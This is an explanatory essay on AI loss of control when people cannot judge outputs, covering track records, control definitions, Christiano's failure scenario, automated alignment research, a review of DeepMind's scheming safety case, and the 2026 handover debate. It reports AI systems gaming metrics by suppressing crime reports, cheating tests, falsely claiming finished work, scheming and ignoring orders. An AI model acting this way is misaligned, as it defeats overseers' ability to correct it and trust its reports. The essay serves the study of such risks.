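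Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and constraints. Each constraint links two variables so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Researchers believe no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems.

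Replacing "nearly all" with "about half" gives a weaker statement that mathematicians had already proved years earlier. Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker statement without indicating that it wasn't the famous conjecture. The formal definitions need checking too, because if "NP-hard" were accidentally defined too loosely, a flawless proof could show almost nothing. A reviewer should also check which axioms the proof uses, since somebody could add the conclusion as an axiom.

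This still leaves people far less to check, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Specialists can make the remaining judgement because they have known for decades what the conjecture should say.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, but they can easily specify the wrong thing. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this gap, but nobody could write down everything that matters for a system that runs a hospital ward.

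Machine-checked proof works best for properties that people can state exactly. A developer might prove that a prescribing system never exceeds a maximum dose. The proof wouldn't show that the maximum is right for a particular patient, or that the patient's records are accurate.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

When nobody can judge an output in advance, people can still record how earlier outputs turned out. They can do this without understanding the system, as long as they can recognise the outcomes.

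The *Brier score* is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating confidence makes it worse.

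Rahman and colleagues used the measure on their human judges, treating confidence in an answer as a probability. Judges who had seen a debate scored 0.231, slightly better than someone who always said 50%. Judges who had heard a single adviser scored 0.335, which is clearly worse than always saying 50% and means they were often sure of wrong answers.

The Brier score is a poor guide to rare disasters, though. Suppose one output in a thousand is catastrophic. A forecaster who always gives the correct risk of 0.1% gets an average score of 0.000999, while one who always gives a risk of zero gets 0.001. That difference of one millionth is too small to detect in any realistic track record.

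### What a clean record can prove

For rare failures, it is more useful to count how many cases have passed without one. If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This gives the auditing rule mentioned earlier, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After *n* cases without a failure, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

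A hundred clean cases exclude a failure rate of 3% or more. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, you need about 30,000 clean cases. If there is one failure, you need about 47,000 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

The rule also holds only if someone would notice every failure. If people recognise only half of them, it takes about 60,000 apparently clean cases to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If nobody can recognise a kind of failure, even after it happens, no number of cases will rule it out. Track records therefore reduce the need for human judgement much less when the harm is subtle than when the outcome is obvious, as with a crashed aircraft or a lost game.

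The assumption that tests are independent is also demanding. Thirty thousand borrowers who repaid their loans during an economic boom don't provide 30,000 independent tests of a lending model, because a recession could make thousands of loans fail together. Similarly, using a program 30,000 times in nearly the same situation tells you little about how it will behave in a different one.

The problem is worse when harm is slow to appear. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and the harm, if any, takes two years to appear. Collecting 30,000 cases takes about seven months, and the last results arrive two years after that. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model, and the record will be of a system that nobody uses any more. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old model until the results are in, but would then have to forgo improvements, including safer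 versions.

Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. The pneumonia models' good record on patients with asthma would have become useless once hospitals used the predictions to send those patients home. KataGo's years of successful play did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

Track records are least useful when failures cause irreversible harm. A system could handle 30,000 cases without a failure and still have a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000, which would produce about three failures in the next 30,000. People may accept that rate if a failure causes a rash but want far stronger evidence if it causes a death. The only way to get that evidence from outcomes is to keep using the system and accept any deaths it causes. People can't build a track record for a failure that could happen only once, such as the collapse of a country's power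 grid. They can test the system in simulations or on smaller grids, but then they have to judge whether those tests resemble real conditions.

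## What people can still control when they cannot judge the outputs

The last step in the argument for loss of control is that people who cannot judge a system's outputs cannot control the system. Whether this follows depends on what "control" means, and companies and researchers use the word in different ways.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company assesses its most advanced models, defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. By this definition, people keep control as long as they can stop or override the system, even if they cannot tell a good output from a bad one.

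Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires:

- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working *control loop*, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts whose own goals fit those of the whole

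When people judge outputs poorly, the control loop breaks at the sensing stage. Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to die of sepsis and uses a warning model that it can switch off at any time. If the staff can't tell that the model is missing cases, the hospital can still switch it off but doesn't achieve its goal. The hospital still has control by Microsoft's definition, but it has lost some control by Chin's.

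Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The hospital's staff might be unable to judge individual warnings, but the hospital could still count its sepsis deaths and replace the model if they rose. So being unable to judge outputs does not imply loss of control under the first definition, and implies it under the second only if people also can't detect failure in some other way.

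### Four levers

People can influence an AI system by giving feedback during training, deciding whether to release it, vetoing individual outputs and correcting it after it has done harm. They need different information for each of these.

To train a model on human feedback, people must say which outputs are better. If raters choose between two answers at random, their ratings push the model in no particular direction. But raters who pick the correct answer only half the time may still prefer the longer one 70% of the time, and training then produces longer answers, or errors that raters approve of. People can still give useful feedback on what they can judge, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests. Developers can hope that what the model learns from this feedback carries over to harder tasks, but they can't easily check whether it does.

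Before releasing a model, a developer must judge whether it is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose one in ten candidate models has a serious hidden fault. If the developer's assessments are no better than chance, about one in ten of the models it releases will have such a fault, however many it rejects. The developer can still hold back every model, or limit releases to a few users and to tasks where mistakes do little damage. It can do this without understanding the model, as long as it understands the tasks.

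To use a veto well, people must be able to tell whether each output is bad. If they can't, they do best to approve everything or refuse everything. They can still refuse whole categories, though. A bank that can't tell which of an agent's payments are mistaken can block every payment above £10,000. This doesn't help the bank catch mistakes among smaller payments, but it limits how much each mistake can cost.

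To correct a system after it causes harm, people must notice the harm and trace it to its cause. This is often, but not always, easier than predicting the harm. If a hospital's death rate rises in the same month that it installs a new model and flu arrives, the hospital may misjudge the cause and withdraw a good model or keep a bad one. If it can't tell which caused the rise, it can return to its old procedure as long as it still has the staff and equipment, but this won't undo the earlier deaths.

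### A switch that nobody knows when to use

People can keep the power to stop a system after they can no longer tell when to use it. Suppose a factory's control system fails disastrously on one day in a thousand, with no warning that the operator can recognise, and the operator has an off switch that always works. Switching the system off on a random 10% of days prevents 10% of the disasters and loses 10% of production, so the factory could do as well by running the system less.

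Now suppose the operator can recognise half of the dangerous days and wrongly stops the system on 1% of the others. With the same switch, the operator then prevents half of the disasters and loses about 1% of production, and all of the improvement comes from better information.

Chin and colleagues list several ways sensing can fail, including distorted readings, measurements that are too coarse and indicators that arrive too late. The switch still works in all of these cases. Wiener made the same point with the example of a patient who has healthy muscles but cannot stand.

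To shut a system down permanently, people only have to decide that the system as a whole isn't worth its risks. They don't have to choose the right moment. But shutting it down becomes disruptive once an organisation depends on it, especially if staff can no longer do the work themselves.

### When the measurements keep improving

People who can't judge outputs may rely on measured results instead, but those can mislead them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a society that gradually loses control while its measurements look good.

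Christiano starts from a limit on trial and error, which works only for goals that people can measure. A campaign can try thousands of messages and keep those that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use this method to help him work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out the others.

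One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and people report half of them. The city uses an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system makes reporting harder. Crime rises 20% to 12,000, but people now report only 30% of crimes, so the official figure falls 28%, from 5,000 to 3,600.

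The city could discover this by asking a sample of residents about crimes they didn't report. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually that work also becomes too complex for people, and they give it to AI systems, which again pursue something measurable. If the city made the survey one of the system's targets, the system might learn to influence the answers.

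In this story, most people may never agree that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree about whether the changes are good. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may still be able to retrain or switch off each system, but they have no agreed reason to do it.

The failure in the essay's first part requires no disobedience. The second part describes a more sudden failure, in which some systems learn to seek influence because doing so helps them score well in training. Military leaders might then give an order and find that automated forces ignore it, which would also be a loss of control under Microsoft's definition.

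In the comments below the essay, Christiano explained that developers could train systems to avoid anything that looks unacceptable to people watching videos of the results. Such systems probably wouldn't kill anyone, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that this partial loss of control could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose nearly all control.

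Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay describes a mechanism but gives no data on how likely it is. ChatGPT's sycophantic update was a small example of the mechanism, but OpenAI noticed it within days. Christiano's scenario depends on harms that are much harder to recognise.

### Safety research that people cannot check

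The release decision covers more outputs at once than the other three levers, and AI systems may soon supply much of the evidence for it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong if they do.

In one proposed plan, AI agents do *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Each generation of agents helps people assess the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. Each round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agents to join the research.

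The plan would fail if the first agents were scheming and sabotaged the research. It would also fail if nobody found a way to make the next generation safe, but then the developers would know they hadn't succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

The danger comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly. It is easy to check whether the code for an experiment runs, but much harder to tell whether a laboratory honesty test shows how a more capable model will behave in the world. Developers can't safely find out by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these prove. If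 people judge this badly, agents that learn from their judgements will make the same mistakes.

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted. But they give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot:

1. Training favours research that people approve, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss.
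2. Agents make mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.
3. Agents share training data, training methods and often the same underlying model, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
4. Agents can produce so much research that people can't keep track of how the studies depend on one another.
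5. Safety methods for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

Wen's experiment with human reviewers supports the first of these reasons, and Goel's comparison of 130 models supports the third. The fifth is a prediction about arguments of a kind nobody has yet had to check.

### How ten sound studies can mislead

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

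Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the developers start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. A study never raises a false alarm, but has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, all ten miss a scheming model with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. After ten clean results, the probability that the model is scheming is then

(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,100.

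Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, every study misses a scheming model. All ten studies then miss a scheming model with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.101. After ten clean results, the probability that the model is scheming is about 0.025, or 1 in 41. This is about a hundred times higher than it would be without that chance, even though no paper has reported a false result. Another ninety clean studies based on the same theory would leave the probability at about 1 in 41.

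The developers could account for this if they knew about the shared theory and how likely it was to be false. Some links between papers are obvious, as when two use the same technique, but others aren't. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. The links can also change suddenly if a new model has an ability that many earlier studies assumed models lacked. An agent could select a few key papers to make the job easier, but people would then have to trust its judgement of which papers matter.

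In most fields, later results expose mistakes. Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades and then corrected themselves. But the error in an over-optimistic safety assessment might come to light only after the developers had deployed a dangerous system, when it could be too late to prevent the harm.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for these tasks, and neither is ready. Developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to check, but they would need a way to know whether the skill carried over. They could also use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't properly handle parts whose errors are linked. One proposal for further research is to have agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies, which people could check more thoroughly.

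The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment in which agents produced a false assessment. It does cite models behaving badly on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People could catch many of these errors fairly easily, and newer models have since replaced both. The case for worry therefore depends on errors becoming harder to see faster than people get better at finding them.

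### A safety case that assumed oversight works

People can also overestimate their own oversight when they assess a model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

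DeepMind argued that a model could cause such harm only if it was aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled people. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked both abilities. Requiring that much stealth depended on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had been good enough in the past, with no formal threat model, worked example or data.

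They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a bad change that nobody had tried to hide.

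CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm. They defined it as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, among other criteria. Both cases were accidents, so they don't directly show that an employee could do such harm on purpose, though a deliberate error could presumably look the same as an accidental one. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, which shows how little time people may have to use a stop button.

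Barrett and colleagues also question the comparison between AI systems and employees, because AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale, make the same mistake in many places and produce more than people can review. The reviewers add that in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, tests of the finished product are never enough by themselves. Assessors also expect evidence about how the organisation designs and runs the system.

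A release decision based on the safety case's argument would have relied on human checks that nobody had shown to be effective. It was unclear whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, where gaps matter less. The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Relying on experts and institutions

People already depend on many things they can't assess. A patient usually can't judge a surgeon's plan, and a passenger can't inspect a jet engine, but it isn't obvious that either has lost control of their life. It might be just as reasonable for people to rely on an AI system they can't check.

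The comparison holds when someone else can check the work. Engineers certify the jet engine, investigators study crashes, and the patient can ask another surgeon. An AI system could earn trust the same way if independent specialists could check its advice and the results soon became clear. The comparison fails when the specialists can't judge the output either. It is also weaker when developers replace the system too often for it to build a track record.

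Doctors also tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of adopting a harmful new treatment. About ten will adopt it, and others can notice that those doctors' patients do worse. If all 1,000 follow one AI model that has a 1% chance of recommending the treatment, the expected number of doctors who adopt it is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that none of them adopts it and a 1% chance that they all do, which would leave no other patients for comparison.

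Institutions can also judge things that no individual can. A large organisation can divide a problem among specialists, run experiments and let rivals look for mistakes. So control needn't weaken as soon as an output is too hard for one reviewer to judge. But an institution can't distinguish two cases if none of its members or instruments can tell them apart, and it needs time to learn from its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

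Institutions can sometimes decide well without knowing whether a system is safe. In the DeepMind review, six people worked about one day a week for three months and found an unsupported claim without testing the model. A developer could release a model only if such reviewers found no serious gaps in the safety argument, which is a judgement people can still make. The developer could still be misled by an argument that looks complete but is wrong, which is the failure Bowkis and colleagues fear.

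### Systems with good aims

If a system reliably pursues its developers' goals, people may not need to judge everything it does. They could ask it to say where it is uncertain, trust its answers and expect it to stop when told. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) accept in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. They add that alignment isn't strictly necessary, since enough safety measures might control a system without it.

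It is hard to know whether a system has good aims. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which isn't an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use, and the systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. This evidence can't settle whether current systems have dangerous aims.

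Uuk and colleagues looked only at *active* loss of control, in which a system resists or evades oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions because they trust the system or face competition, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque to oversee. People who can't judge outputs are at risk of passive loss even if the system never resists them. Passive loss would be much less harmful if the system had good aims, but the system could still make mistakes, as AlphaGo did at move 79 even though its objective was to win.

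### Limited permissions and reversible actions

People can also protect themselves by limiting what a system can do. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices but has its bank cap the payments at £2,000 a day. If someone checks the account every week, the agent can misspend at most £14,000 before anyone notices. Nobody has to judge a payment in advance. The company only has to trust the bank to enforce the cap and know that the payments can't cause some other, larger loss.

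Keeping actions reversible offers similar protection, but only if people notice the harm while they can still undo it. A company that keeps daily backups for 30 days can recover from an agent that deletes its customer records, because someone will notice at once. If the agent instead slightly alters a few records each day and nobody notices for 45 days, every remaining backup contains errors. Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a secret or giving a patient a fatal dose.

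Limiting what a system can do is the best reply to the claim that people who can't judge its outputs can't control it. In Utah's acne pilot, the system can prescribe only a few mild treatments, which has already made a fairly weak check tolerable. People don't need to know the system's aims to use this approach, and it works equally well against mistakes and deception, as long as the limits hold.

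Tight limits on what an AI system can do also prevent useful work. An agent that can't change a hospital's records can't correct them, and a system that only advises can't respond within milliseconds. Harm can also build up from many permitted actions. An agent that writes one misleading message does little damage, but millions of copies of that agent could change public opinion without any of them exceeding its permissions.

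People also tend to loosen limits over time. If an agent has paid invoices for a year without a known mistake, the company may raise the cap to £20,000 and later to £200,000. Each increase is a new release decision, and the company again needs to know whether the system is safe enough. The first year's record is weak evidence about rare or hidden mistakes. Limits therefore reduce the need for judgement most when an organisation sets them by how much harm it can bear and doesn't raise them just because nothing has gone wrong.

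### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should eventually hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. In their view, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

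Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

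Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, but could save lives by doing some tasks with less human involvement, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds new AI. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks.

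The distinction makes sense given what people can judge. Passengers choose where a self-driving car goes, crashes are visible, and a city can ban the cars if they crash too often. People therefore keep control of the goal and can tell how well the system achieves it. A system that governed society would also decide which goals to pursue, and people would have no equivalent of crash statistics to show whether it had chosen the right ones. Even if it governed well, people would have lost the ability to set goals, which is the first thing Chin and colleagues require for control.

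But a series of tasks can amount to something close to governing. Suppose a state uses AI to draft its welfare rules, decide who qualifies and measure whether the rules work. Each task has an end, and elected politicians still sign the law. But if they can't judge the draft, the decisions or the measurements, their signature has little effect on what happens. Society loses control in much this way in Christiano's scenario, without choosing to hand it over.

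### Microsoft's draft code for its models

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft has at least tried to turn the idea into rules. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

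THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* sets out a broader plan that likewise favours specialised systems that stay within limits over highly autonomous ones.

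If a model accepts shutdown, people can stop it, but they still have to know when to. The rule about failing tasks may help more with that. A model that works around a safety rule may deliver a finished program that looks fine, but if it gives up instead, anyone can see that the task is unfinished. People can then investigate without having to find the problem in the output themselves. The rule doesn't help when a model follows every instruction and is still wrong. Microsoft also hadn't yet used the draft in training when it published it, so nobody knows how reliably its models would obey.
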